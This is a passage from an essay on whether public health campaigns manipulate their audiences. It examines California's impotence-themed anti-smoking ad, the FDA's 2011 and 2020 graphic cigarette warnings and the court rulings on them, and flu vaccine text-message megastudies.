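The link between smoking and impotence is real. California Healthline's *ANTI-SMOKING ADS* reported that a urologist at the campaign's launch cited a study in which smokers had 50 percent more impotence than nonsmokers. That figure has held up well. In *Smoking and Risk of Erectile Dysfunction*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2013) pooled four studies that had followed men for years and found that current smokers had about 1.5 times the odds of erectile dysfunction compared with men who had never smoked. The US Surgeon General added the condition to the list of diseases that smoking causes in January 2014, according to Urology Times' *Erectile dysfunction added to list of conditions caused by smoking* (2014).

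Many smokers also did not know about the link. Ipsos' *120,000 Men Impotent Due to Smoking* describes a 1999 poll of 702 British smokers, most of whom were unaware of the risk.

The word "leading" is misleading here, because a leading cause of a problem can still be unlikely to cause it in any particular person. All four smokers in the advertisement wilt, and the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified*, points out that they are remarkably young. Few men of that age have serious erectile dysfunction. In *Erectile Dysfunction in a Sample of Sexually Active Young Adult Men*, Calzo, Austin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,660 American men aged 18 to 31, of whom 2.9 percent reported moderate to severe erectile dysfunction and another 11.3 percent reported mild erectile dysfunction. Broader definitions give higher numbers. In a 2021 survey that ISSM's *Prevalence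 of Erectile Dysfunction in the United States* summarizes, 17.9 percent of men aged 18 to 24 met the criteria, though most cases across all ages were mild.

Suppose 3 in 100 young nonsmokers have a serious problem. If smoking multiplies the odds by 1.5, then between 4 and 5 in 100 young smokers will have one. Even this is a guess, because the men in the four long-term studies were all 40 or older.

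However, a smoker approaching sixty who saw "Gala Event" and became quite worried would have been about right. Calzo's team cites a national survey in which 44 percent of American men in their sixties had the condition, and multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 54 percent. But Belshé wanted to reach men in their twenties, and chose the theme because those men don't worry about what will happen to them at sixty.

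A young man who quits because he expects to be impotent soon has made a mistake, so on Noggle's account the advertisement has manipulated him. Another might quit because he learned something true, or because the limp cigarettes made smoking look silly. It is hard to say how many viewers reacted in each way. SRITA's *Limp*, the Stanford archive's page on advertisements of this type, says that nobody has studied how well they work on men. *The impact of specific health warning messages on Chinese young people’s perception*, a randomized survey experiment, provides some evidence that the theme can influence people. Written warnings about male sexual dysfunction had a clearer effect on young people's willingness to quit than warnings about heart, lung or digestive disease. But this doesn't show whether the people influenced had an accurate idea of their risk.

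### Good for whom, and by whose lights

People who call a campaign benevolent may mean that the sender wants to help, that the campaign does help, or that it gives the audience something the audience itself wants. These meanings are easy to confuse.

The department's motives were mostly good, but not entirely. Critics had attacked Governor Pete Wilson's administration for diverting $67 million from anti-tobacco work in 1994. When the new campaign began in 1997, the state's health and welfare secretary said its advertisements proved the administration's commitment to the cause.

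The effect of "Gala Event" is unknown. Fujinaka's history lists a fall in adult smoking from 18.6 percent in 1996 to 18.2 percent in 1997 under the campaign's outcome, but the advertisement can't have caused that fall because it first aired in 1998.

What the audience wanted is an even harder question. The department singled out young men because they had heard the health warnings and kept smoking. Some of them surely wanted to quit and couldn't. Others may have decided that they enjoyed smoking enough to accept the risk, and steering these men away from cigarettes for their own sake is paternalism. Philosophers usually distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice isn't fully the person's own (because of addiction or misinformation, for example), from hard paternalism, which overrides even an informed and voluntary choice. There is a good case that anti-smoking campaigns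 are soft, since nicotine is addictive and Fujinaka cites research that almost 90 percent of smokers start before they turn 18.

Wilkinson defends some manipulative health campaigns despite being sceptical of paternalism. In the abstract of *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, Wilkinson accuses public health advocates of overvaluing health, undervaluing autonomy and exaggerating the influence of marketing. The abstract treats smoking as the only case in which there is enough evidence that people's unhealthy choices are mistaken enough to justify interference.

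### Manipulating people who are already manipulated

Wilkinson begins by explaining why manipulation seems wrong. Part of autonomy is independence, or freedom from other people's control, and a manipulator takes control of someone. That is objectionable even if the manipulator is right about what would be good for that person.

But Wilkinson goes on to argue that smokers were not independent to begin with. Tobacco companies had spent years presenting cigarettes as manly and sexy. They were also spending several billion dollars a year on advertising, while California spent almost $116 million in total between 1989 and 1997. So a manipulative health message doesn't interrupt free and sober deliberation. Any effect it has on a smoker whom the industry has already manipulated will be one of two kinds.

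It may free him, which Wilkinson calls de-manipulation. He might realize that there is another side to the story and start thinking for himself, or he might conclude that everybody is lying. The conflicting messages might put him on his guard, or he might get so tired of them that he ignores them all. In each case nobody controls him any longer, so he has gained autonomy.

Or the health agency may replace the tobacco company as the one manipulating the smoker. He throws away his cigarettes, "convinced of the appalling certainty of impotence." He is still manipulated, but no more than before, so the two outcomes are equal in terms of autonomy. He is also healthier, and since health is valuable, the agency's manipulation leads to the better outcome.

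Wilkinson contrasts the Californian advertisement with a campaign for breast screening that relies on sentimental appeals to family, mothers' guilt and a selective presentation of the evidence. As far as Wilkinson knows, nobody is successfully manipulating women into avoiding mammograms. The campaign therefore has no rival influence to cancel or replace, and women who respond to it just lose some independence. Its organizers could have motives as good as California's. So if the Californian advertisement is easier to defend, that is because of what the tobacco companies did, not because the department had a good purpose.

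The defense also has conditions. De-manipulation is better than replacement where it is possible. The agency's methods must be no worse than its opponent's. Wilkinson thinks it is bad to sell cigarettes with a wordless cowboy and worse to lie about their effects on health. Health must also be worth what people give up for it, and it isn't always, since someone might reasonably prefer cheap and enjoyable junk food. Smokers might have recovered their autonomy without help, and Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows whether a counter-campaign speeds this up or slows it down. An agency caught using tricks may lose the public's trust.

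Wilkinson's argument depends on the result being better for this smoker, given what he cares about, and hardly at all on motive. If a company that makes nicotine gum had run "Gala Event" purely to sell gum, the smoker would have ended up just as healthy and just as manipulated, so the same reasoning would apply equally well.

### Whether autonomy is really a tie

There is a tie only if the industry was already influencing the viewer. Congress banned cigarette commercials from television and radio in 1970, so hardly any man under 30 in 1998 could remember seeing one. Tobacco companies still reached young people in other ways. California Healthline's *CIGARETTE MARKETING* reports a study of 1,752 Californian adolescents who said in 1993 that they were determined never to smoke. Those who had or wanted a tobacco company's promotional item, or had a favorite cigarette advertisement, were three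 times more likely to have considered or tried smoking by 1996. Some of them may have liked the advertisements because they were already becoming curious about smoking. But the industry spent billions of dollars on marketing, and it would be surprising if that spending had no influence at all.

Still, some people start smoking because their friends do. They have independence to lose, and so do nonsmokers who pick up a false belief about other people's sex lives from watching "Gala Event." Television reaches all these viewers, but Wilkinson's argument can justify the advertisement's effect only on those whom the industry had manipulated. For everyone else, the case is more like breast screening.

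The new influence also may not displace the old one. A man might still believe that smoking makes him attractive while also believing that it will soon make him impotent. He then has two mistaken beliefs instead of one, and two organizations are influencing him. If he keeps smoking and only feels worse about it, he gets no health benefit to make up for this.

Whether California's methods were worse than the tobacco industry's depends on which of the industry's methods we consider. Giving a misleading impression about a medical risk seems more serious than showing a cowboy on a horse in an advertisement, but mild compared with the industry's record of denying that nicotine is addictive.

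Wilkinson also takes seriously the worry that two wrongs don't make a right. If manipulation is wrong because it is bad for people, then replacing one manipulator with another whose influence is healthier does no wrong. But if manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people, the second manipulator may add a wrong even while reducing the harm. Wilkinson suggests that gains in health might still outweigh this wrong when autonomy is no worse off.

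Suppose a thief takes a man's wallet, and a second thief steals it from the first and uses the money to fix the man's teeth. The man is no poorer than he was after the first theft, and his teeth are better. He still has a complaint against the second thief, who could have given the money back.

The same California campaign included a print advertisement, "Truth vs. Advertising," which showed 20 glamorous cigarette advertisements alongside what the companies had known about their product. Someone who reads it learns how the industry has been trying to influence them. Belshé had told a newspaper that children needed "real evidence that they're being manipulated by the tobacco industry." "Gala Event" may also have shown this influence to some extent, since asking men whether they still think cigarettes are sexy reminds them that somebody wanted them to think so.

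Exposing the industry brought its own problems. The state had earlier dropped spots with an anti-industry tone under pressure from tobacco companies, and California Healthline reported that the state had pulled two television advertisements when faced with a lawsuit. That might explain why a cautious official would prefer an advertisement showing limp cigarettes, but a man who had been misled about his own body would hardly accept it as a justification.

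### An admission from inside the profession

Wilkinson treats manipulation as something health agencies can avoid. In 1994 the American communication researcher Kim Witte argued in *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research* that they can't. Campaigners say they educate and raise awareness, but Witte held that their real goal is to manipulate people into healthy behavior and that they should admit it.

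Witte concludes that in health communication "one cannot not manipulate," because every message includes some facts and leaves out others, frames them in some way, and puts them in some order, and these choices all change what people decide. In one experiment on lung cancer treatment, 47 percent of people preferred radiation to surgery when the risks were described in terms of deaths, but only 18 percent did when the same risks were described in terms of survival.

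This conclusion is hasty. Witte defines manipulating as influencing people to do what we want, which covers all persuasion, including giving someone an excellent argument. The cancer experiment shows that wording matters, but a doctor who knows this can give patients both sets of figures.

Witte is more convincing about the practical problem. Witte was the only communication expert on a Michigan committee on radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in basements. Scientists proposed releasing all the evidence and letting residents decide. Witte objected that journalists would pick out the scariest parts, and argued that the committee should work out whether radon was a serious risk, decide what residents should do, and write messages to get them to do it.

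Witte proposed three guidelines. First, communicators should settle on a health goal before they write anything. Second, the goal should serve the common good, meaning the greatest good for the greatest number. Witte says that the Bible, the Koran, the Torah and the Vedic writings all support this standard. Third, the community should decide what its common good is, through an elected or appointed panel of perhaps 10 or 12 people from its various interest groups. The panel would work with experts to rank health threats and remedies, set targets, and advise the local health department on what messages to send and how to frame them. Communication specialists would then write the messages.

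Witte thinks good motives are not enough, because officials may confuse their agency's good with the public's. The panel is supposed to supply the audience's own view. This would be better than officials deciding alone, but a community's view of its good isn't the same as each member's view of their own. A panel of a dozen sensible Californians might well have approved "Gala Event" without including any 22-year-old smokers.

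None of the guidelines requires anyone to tell the audience how a message works. California did rather well here, since Belshé openly told reporters that impotence might deter young men when cancer and heart disease might not. Viewers who read the newspapers could have known why they were seeing limp cigarettes, but they would not have learned how small the risk of impotence was at their age.

### Frightening people for their own good

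Amy Fairchild and Ronald Bayer, public health professors who work on history and ethics, have defended some campaigns that set out to frighten people. In their 2021 Undark article, *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep*, they describe how ethicists came to argue that fear could help people see what was in their own interest. Fear could counter the efforts of industries that made tobacco, fat and sugar alluring, and it could make population statistics feel personal. The point about industry resembles Wilkinson's argument. The point about statistics is stronger, because it implies that frightening people need not be manipulative. Someone who knows the death rate from smoking but feels nothing about it may not have fully understood it.

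This defense works only if the fear fits the risk. Fujinaka cites research finding that a third of the young Californians who took up smoking each year would die of diseases it caused. It is appropriate to be badly frightened by that. California had tried warning young men about their long-term health and found that this had little effect. It then turned to a fear that suited its purpose better but fitted the risk at their age much less well.

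The defense also assumes that frightening people helps them, but experts disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that scared people become defensive and that fear rarely works, while supporters find that it improves attitudes, intentions and behavior. Fairchild and Bayer think the evidence that fear works is compelling, most of all for smoking. Simon Chapman (2018), in *Is It Unethical to Use Fear in Public Health Campaigns*, agrees, and suspects that people who say fear doesn't work often dislike it for other reasons, since they seldom complain about cheerful campaigns that fail.

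One of those reasons is stigma. Riley, Ulrich and colleagues (2017), in *Decreasing Smoking but Increasing Stigma*, accept that anti-tobacco campaigns have strong public health benefits but worry about their effect on people with lung cancer. Chapman replies that hardly anyone objects to campaigns that shame drunk drivers or polluters. But drunk drivers, unlike cancer patients, endanger other people. "Gala Event" has a similar problem. In Calzo's survey, young men who took antidepressants had more than three times the odds of moderate to severe erectile dysfunction, even after the researchers allowed for depression. If such a man has never smoked, he gets no health benefit from watching a woman walk away from an impotent man in disgust. Witte's greatest good for the greatest number offers him little protection, because a good total result can include a bad result for him.

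Guilt raises a separate problem of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both exaggeration and making someone feel guilty as examples of manipulative tactics. If a screening campaign makes a woman feel that she is failing her children by missing a mammogram, and she isn't failing them, her guilt is mistaken even if the scan finds a tumor. This objection holds even if the campaign saves lives. Chapman is right that it is perverse to withhold life-changing information because it upsets people, but that point doesn't apply to false guilt, which isn't information.

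Other critics doubt that campaigners know what is good for their audience. Kathryn MacKay, in *A Feminist Analysis of Anti-Obesity Campaigns*, argues that manipulative campaigns oppress the people they target and undermine the sense of authority over their own lives that people need to change their health habits. *Public health, pluralism, and the telos of political virtue* reports the related complaint that health promotion forces the values of a dominant middle class on everyone else. Showing that campaigners mean well, or that people lost weight, doesn't answer either objection.

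Audiences disagree, which complicates the obvious remedy of asking them. From 2005, New York City ran frightening advertisements about smoking and obesity, which the public largely welcomed. In 2010 it tried the same approach with "It's Never Just HIV," aimed at young men of color who have sex with men. Columbia Public Health's *Are Scare Tactics Off the Table for Public Health Campaigns Targeting HIV* reports that the sharpest criticism came from people who saw themselves as socially vulnerable, and that by 2015 the city seemed to have stopped using fear in its HIV campaigns. Yet the gay rights activist Larry Kramer, whom BioEdge quotes, complained that the advertisements were "not strong enough," while the journalist Gus Cairns called the campaign "sadistic and bullying."

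## American cigarette warnings chosen first for impact and then for understanding

The FDA chose pictures for American cigarette packs in 2011 and again in 2020. Both times it acted under a law meant to protect people from tobacco and paired the pictures with true sentences. But in 2011 it mainly looked for pictures that provoked a strong reaction, and in 2020 it looked for warnings that taught people something. Since the law's purpose and the truth of the words stayed the same, the two rounds make a useful comparison of selection methods.

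### Nine pictures chosen for impact

In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which contained nine new warnings, such as "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you," and required the FDA to add color pictures of smoking's effects on health. The warnings were to fill the top half of the front and back of every pack. The existing warnings dated from 1984 and took up 4 percent of the pack, on one side. In one survey, half of adults said they never or rarely noticed them.

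The FDA drew up 36 pictures and tested them in an internet study of about 18,000 people. The participants were adult smokers, smokers aged 18 to 24, and teenagers who smoked or seemed likely to start. Each person saw one warning once. Some, chosen at random, saw a pack with a picture and a warning across the top half, while others saw a pack with only the words, on the side. The study therefore couldn't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the warning's size and position, but it was a fair way to compare one picture with another.

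Participants said how the pack made them feel, including whether they felt "depressed," "discouraged" or "afraid." They rated whether the warning was believable, meaningful and convincing, much as people do on perceived-effectiveness scales, and whether the pack was difficult to look at. The FDA classed all of these as measures of salience. It also asked what people believed about the risks of smoking, how likely smokers were to try to quit in the next 30 days, and how likely teenagers were to be smoking in a year. Finally, it tested whether people remembered the warning's words immediately and a week later.

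Seeing a pack once had little effect on intentions. Only four of the nine pictures the FDA eventually chose had a detectable effect on beliefs about the risks of smoking in any of the groups. So the agency relied mainly on salience to choose among the pictures. It argued that emotional reactions come early in a process that leads to new beliefs and finally to quitting, and it cited research in which smokers who reacted more strongly to warnings were more likely to cut down or quit. O'Keefe distrusts this kind of evidence, since smokers already inclined to quit may also react more strongly.

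To illustrate the warning "Cigarettes are addictive," the FDA chose a photograph of a man smoking through a hole in his throat. Of the pictures proposed for that warning, it provoked the strongest emotional reactions, and it strengthened adults' beliefs about the risks. But a week later, 56 percent of the young adults who had seen the photograph recalled the words, compared with 74 percent of those who had seen the words alone. The FDA expected recall to improve once smokers saw the warning repeatedly.

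The agency did pay some attention to what people believed. For the warning about smoke and children, it passed over images of a crying girl and a girl in an oxygen mask because adults who saw them were less likely than adults who saw only the words to believe that secondhand smoke harms nonsmokers. It chose an image of a baby with smoke drifting toward him instead. But it kept a drawing of a baby in an incubator because it scored so well on salience, even though the drawing had weakened teenagers' beliefs about the risks to smokers.

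The public could comment on the pictures before the FDA chose. One person wrote that they crossed a line and were an effort to manipulate people. The FDA answered that it wanted to inform people, and that the pictures were disturbing because the diseases are. That answer is reasonable, but the agency's response to complaints that particular pictures were gross or offensive is harder to defend. It replied that pictures provoking strong emotions can make smokers more likely to quit, so such a complaint counted, if anything, in the picture's favor.

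### What the court objected to

Five tobacco companies sued, arguing that the warnings violated their freedom of speech. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to throw out the picture warnings. American law lets the government make a seller disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information without much justification. If a required message goes beyond that, the government has to prove that the message directly serves a substantial interest.

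Judge Brown, writing for the majority, thought the pictures did go beyond it. She conceded that none was patently false, but held that the FDA mainly wanted them to provoke emotion, or at most to shock people into remembering the text. She thought people might take the picture of a man with a hole in his throat to mean that smokers commonly need this operation. She saw no health information in the pictures of a crying woman and a man in a T-shirt reading "I QUIT." Every warning also carried the number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, and Brown considered the pictures and the number together an attempt to "browbeat consumers into quitting."

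The FDA therefore had to prove that the warnings would reduce smoking, and it couldn't. Canada's smoking rate fell from 24 percent in the year before picture warnings appeared to 21 percent in 2002, but Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public places. The FDA's own economic analysis predicted that the American warnings would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percent, and the agency admitted that it could not distinguish this figure from zero.

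Brown was right that this was poor evidence that the pictures would work. She also inferred from the lack of data that such warnings are probably not very effective. That argument is much weaker, because a real effect can be hard to find in national statistics when taxes and laws are changing at the same time.

The FDA also claimed a separate interest in communicating the risks effectively. Brown asked what it meant by "effective." If it meant that fewer people would smoke, the interest was not separate, and if it meant something else, the FDA could define success however it liked. Anyone who tests messages should be able to answer Brown's question. The FDA had treated its salience scores as a sign that people would both understand the warnings and quit, but a score can easily be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other.

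Still, the ruling does not show that the pictures were manipulative. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the government may use "shock, shame, and moral opprobrium" to discourage smoking. The two judges were troubled that the government was forcing companies to carry its message on their own products. Their decision would not help a smoker who felt browbeaten by a government television spot.

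### The dissent on emotion and fact

Judge Rogers, who dissented, thought the majority had misread the pictures by separating them from their words. The man with the hole in his throat appeared beside "Cigarettes are addictive" and showed that some people can't stop smoking even after cancer surgery. The government's lawyer had told the court that half of patients with head and neck cancer keep smoking. The picture beside "Smoking can kill you" showed a dead man with a stapled chest on an autopsy table, and Rogers pointed out that a coffin or a gravestone would have conveyed the same message. The man in the T-shirt, who looked healthy, appeared with a warning that quitting greatly reduces the risks.

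Rogers mainly argued that "factually accurate, emotive, and persuasive are not mutually exclusive descriptions." People who understand what smoking does will probably be upset, and some will decide not to smoke. Neither reaction shows that anyone has misled them. If provoking emotion disqualified a warning, the government would have the least freedom to warn people about the most dangerous products.

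This seems right. But Rogers also accepted the FDA's claim that people take in a warning better when it provokes a strong reaction, so choosing pictures by salience was itself a way of informing people. She relied on the wider research for this, and the FDA's own study supports it less. Young adults may have forgotten the sentence about addiction because they remembered the man in the photograph, and they may have learned more from the photograph than they could have from the sentence. To find out, the agency would have had to ask them what they thought the photograph meant.

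Rogers would have upheld everything except the telephone number. She reasoned that "QUIT NOW" is an instruction, not a fact about health, and that the FDA had not considered gentler ways of offering help, such as a leaflet inside the pack. That reasoning is sensible for deciding what companies must print. But for the smoker, the number may have been the least troubling part of the design, since Rogers herself cited good evidence that quitlines help people stop, and anyone who doesn't want to call can ignore the number.

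### Eleven warnings chosen for what they taught

The full court declined to rehear the case, and the FDA started again. Its new rule, *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), had eleven warnings, and the agency said it had used "different criteria" from those of 2011. It said its purpose was now to improve public understanding of the risks, and it denied that its real interest was in reducing smoking. Most people know that smoking is bad for them, but the agency found that many don't know how many different diseases it causes, so it favored warnings about less familiar consequences.

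The FDA first tested the text without pictures. In a study of 2,505 people, it compared new sentences with the nine that Congress had written. It judged them mainly by whether people said the information was new to them and whether they said they had learned something, not by fear or intention to quit. On these two measures, nearly all the new sentences did significantly better than nearly all of Congress's. The agency then paired sentences with pictures and compared the pairs with the 1984 warnings in a final study.

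A certified medical illustrator made the pictures, working with the FDA's own doctors. They were meant to show each condition as it commonly appears, with nothing unnecessary. The agency tested the words and pictures separately and together, on several groups of people, to make sure nobody would misread them. It left out the telephone number and used no pictures of crying women or T-shirts.

Some of the new pictures are still hard to look at, including a large tumor on the head and neck and a pair of feet with missing toes. Others are much milder, such as a blood glucose monitor and a urine specimen cup, and would probably have scored low on the 2011 scale of fear and discouragement. Both sets include diseased lungs, and a smoker who compared the two versions could not tell that the FDA had chosen the first mainly because it disturbed people and the second for what it taught them.

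Erectile dysfunction is also among the eleven. California's health department had used the condition in "Gala Event" because it expected young men to find impotence more alarming than cancer. The FDA says it warns about less familiar consequences because people don't know about them, which is a better reason to put a warning on a pack than how much it will alarm people.

The new criteria also have problems. A test of whether information is new favors surprising facts over important ones. Hardly anyone will learn anything from "Smoking can kill you," though it matters more to most smokers than learning about cataracts. People can also say they have learned something that they have in fact misunderstood. Critics noted that participants found many of the new sentences less believable than Congress's, and that eight of the proposed warnings seemed less factual to people than the 1984 ones. The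 FDA replied that people tend to be skeptical of things they haven't heard before, and that the vast majority had judged every warning to be factual. This is plausible, but it means that the agency set aside its audience's doubts in 2020, as it had set aside their disgust in 2011.

The most serious criticism was that the FDA had not tested whether the warnings left people with an accurate idea of how likely each disease was. Critics said the agency's own draft guidance recommends such a test for companies that want to market a tobacco product as less risky. The FDA did not accept that omitting the test made the warnings misleading.

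### In court again

The companies sued over the new warnings too. Counter Tobacco's *FDA Releases Final Rule on Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings* reported in 2021 that litigation had pushed the start date from June 2021 to January 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected the companies' free-speech argument. It held that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial even if they provoked emotion. On that point the court was much closer to Rogers than to Brown.

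The case then went back to a trial judge in Texas, who postponed the rule in January 2025 for a different reason. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, the Fifth Circuit upheld that delay in August 2026 because the companies had shown that the FDA probably exceeded its authority. Congress had let the agency adjust the existing warnings, but it had created two new ones. The FDA had argued that the law allows it to change the text of the warnings whenever doing so would improve public understanding, and does not fix their number at nine.

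Whether there are nine warnings or eleven has nothing to do with manipulation, since a set of either size could be manipulative or honest. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026), Robert Califf, a cardiologist who used to run the FDA, calls the difference trivial compared with the lives at stake. When he wrote in September 2026, the companies were still keeping the new warnings off American packs, although 140 countries require picture warnings.

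Califf also thinks most people would wonder why the 2020 rule doesn't estimate how many lives the warnings would save. The omission is odd for a health agency, but it fits the new justification, since an agency that says it is informing people doesn't need to predict that they will quit. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost up to $1.6 billion and would break even if the information on each pack was worth about one cent.

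Tobacco companies and other critics suspected that the agency still wanted to reduce smoking and had stopped saying so. Many of its officials surely hoped that people would quit. That need not matter, even on Klenk's demanding account, because someone can hope for a result and still use only methods that show people their reasons. Klenk might object that an agency that informs people only because a court left it no alternative is like Gorin's politician, who gives sound arguments because they win elections. But the choice of test limited what the FDA could do, whatever its officials wanted, because a sentence that frightened people and taught them nothing had no advantage in the 2020 study.

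### Whether a vivid picture helps people grasp a risk

Brown treated emotion as a sign that a message had stopped informing. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2012), in *Image-based required disclosures are unconstitutional*, replied that reason and emotion can't be separated so easily, and that people can't think without the ability to feel. Even prices provoke bad feelings that make people want a product less, but nobody concludes that a price tag isn't factual.

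A picture can also correct a misunderstanding that remains after someone reads a written warning. Rogers quoted a trial court's finding that most people don't fully understand "what it would be like to experience either those diseases or addiction itself." Suppose a smoker reads "fatal lung disease" and imagines dying quietly in his sleep at eighty. He believes the warning but misunderstands it. A picture of a man struggling to breathe would bring him closer to the truth, and if it frightened him, that would be partly because he understood the warning better.

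A picture can't easily show how likely a harm is, so the comparison with prices fails here. A higher price usually comes as a bigger shock, but a photograph of a tumor looks the same whether the tumor develops in one smoker in three or one in three thousand. If half of head and neck cancer patients keep smoking, the man with the hole in his throat is a fair picture of addiction. But that statistic doesn't show how many smokers will end up with a hole in their throat, which is what Brown thought people would get wrong.

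Two of the 2011 pictures show how much this can matter. Rogers cited an estimate that half of smokers who become addicted by the age of 18 will die early from a disease caused by tobacco. A teenager who sees the man on the autopsy table and becomes badly frightened of dying from cigarettes is therefore about as afraid as the risk warrants. The picture of the crying woman appeared with the warning "Tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in nonsmokers." By the figures Rogers cited, secondhand smoke causes about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers, or roughly one for every 100,000 people in the country. The risk is higher for someone who lives with a smoker, and secondhand smoke also causes heart disease. But a nonsmoker who became as frightened of lung cancer as the teenager was of cigarettes would be making the kind of mistake that, on Noggle's account, makes a warning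 manipulative.

Neither of the FDA's main tests could have caught this. The 2011 salience scores had no level at which a reaction counted as too strong, and in 2020 people could truthfully say they had learned something even if they now thought a rare disease was common. Some commenters on the 2011 pictures claimed that adults already overestimate the risks of smoking. The FDA disagreed, citing much research showing that many smokers underestimate their own risk. Both claims could be true of different people, and the same picture would then correct some smokers' beliefs and distort others'.

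An agency could fairly easily test whether a warning makes people's estimates of risk more accurate. It could show the warning to a random half of a group, ask everyone how many of every 100 lifelong smokers will get a disease, and compare each half's answers with the real figure. It could then reject any picture that moved people further from the truth, or add the figure to the warning. Some of the pictures chosen for understanding in 2020 might fail this test, while some of those chosen for impact in 2011 might well pass.

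## Flu vaccine text messages chosen by vaccination rates

The FDA chose its cigarette warnings by asking people what they felt or what they had learned. A clinic that texts patients about flu shots can test its messages more directly, because its records show who got a shot. In the fall of 2020, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their partners used such records to compare dozens of texts in two megastudies, which are field experiments that test many interventions at once on the same population and outcome.

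This is a very clear case of choosing messages for their effect on behavior, though a mild one. Health authorities recommend flu shots for nearly everyone, and the most effective texts were a sentence or two long and contained nothing false about flu or the vaccine. But one of them told patients that a shot had been "reserved" for them, and it isn't clear that anyone had reserved one.

### Two experiments in one flu season

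The first experiment took place at 90 primary care practices in two northeastern US health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger Health. Small teams of behavioral scientists wrote 19 sets of texts. One set linked to a video about catching the flu, another invited patients to dedicate their shot to a loved one, and another told a joke. The researchers randomly assigned patients with a routine appointment to get either one of these sets in the three days before the appointment or only the usual appointment reminder. They then counted who got a flu shot during those three days or at the appointment.

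Two papers report this experiment. The main paper, from 2021, is an interim analysis of 47,306 patients with appointments up to the end of December 2020. The researchers published it early to help with the COVID-19 vaccination effort. *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages* (Patel, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole season up to March 2021, with 74,811 patients. Because the two samples largely overlap, the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

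The same pair of texts ranked first in both analyses. One, sent three days before the appointment, told patients that it was flu season and a vaccine was available for them. The other, sent a day before the appointment, reminded them that a flu vaccine "has been reserved for your appointment."

*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) describes the second experiment, which tested 22 sets of texts on Walmart pharmacy customers. The winning set also had two texts. The first mentioned that customers could get a flu shot at Walmart, and the second, sent three days later, read, "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart." Jon Bogard and Noah Goldstein of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), designed both winning sets with the Pennsylvania group, according to *Text Messages with “Reserved for You” Messaging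 Boosted Flu Vaccine Rates*, an announcement from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

| | Clinics, to December 2020 | Clinics, whole season | Walmart pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47,306 | 74,811 | 689,693 |
| Sets of texts | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| Vaccinated without these texts | 42% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Gain from the best set | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
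| Best set, after the researchers' correction for luck | 2.8 | – | 2.7 |

A gain of two points means 2,000 extra vaccinations for every 100,000 people texted, at a cost of a few cents each.

The organizers of the pharmacy experiment received more than 30 designs and kept nine, partly by guessing which would have the most impact, as Duckworth and Milkman (2022) explain in *A guide to megastudies*. Neither the experts nor the lay people they asked to forecast the results expected the "waiting for you" texts to do best. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared expert forecasts for this and other experiments with the crude assumption that no message has any effect, and the experts were no more accurate. If experts can't predict which message will work, an agency has to run the experiment to find out.

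### How much of a top score is luck

In the full-season analysis, the best set of texts raised the vaccination rate by 3.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) from 1.3 to 4.9. The average set raised it by 1.8 points. This difference probably overstates the advantage of the best wording. A set can rank first partly because the patients who happened to get it were keener on vaccination, and luck of this kind usually contributes to the top result when 19 sets are compared. Statisticians call the resulting exaggeration the winner's curse.

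The size of the exaggeration is easy to estimate. The interval extends 1.8 points on either side of 3.1, which is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.92. That figure combines luck in the group that got the text with luck in the group that didn't. If the groups are the same size, each one's share is 0.92 divided by the square root of two, or 0.65. The sizes do match: 3,742 patients got no extra text, and the other 71,069 made up 19 groups averaging 3,740. Luck in the no-text group raises or lowers all 19 scores together, so only the 0.65 affects their order. The highest of 19 random draws lies, on average, 1.84 standard errors above the mean. So if all 19 sets were equally good, the expected top score would be

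1.8 + (1.84 × 0.65) ≈ 3.0 points.

The actual top score was 3.1. The spread of the scores was also close to what chance would produce, with a standard deviation of 0.73 points against an expected 0.65. Patel and colleagues ran a formal test and could not rule out that all 19 sets had the same effect.

In *Making megastudies more effective*, Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022) simulated 19 people flipping identical coins with a true advantage of 2.1 points over a control coin. Each person flipped about as many times as there were patients in a group in the early analysis. On average, the luckiest flipper beat the control coin by 4.0 points. The best text in that analysis had scored 4.6. When the researchers corrected the texts' actual scores for luck, the scores moved 71 to 88 percent of the way toward the average. A correction of that size would lower the full-season winner's score from 3.1 points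 to between 2.0 and 2.2.

The average gain of 1.8 points still supports texting patients, because it comes from all 19 groups together and nobody picked it for being high. It remains uncertain whether "reserved for you" adds anything to an ordinary reminder.

The first experiment's ranking is weak evidence on that question. Three of the 19 sets described the shot as reserved for the patient, and all three finished in the top five, which would happen only about once in a hundred times if the order were random. But the researchers had scored the texts on 17 attributes, and with that many, at least one was likely to line up with success by chance. In the full-season data, the link between "reserved" wording and a text's success was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared texts, though it was when they compared individual patients.

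The Walmart result is better evidence because it comes from different people. Any chance variation that raised the result for "reserved for you" in the clinics could not have raised the result for "waiting for you" in the pharmacies. The pharmacy groups were also about eight times as large, so chance mattered less, and the researchers' correction lowered the top message's estimated effect only from 2.9 points to 2.7.

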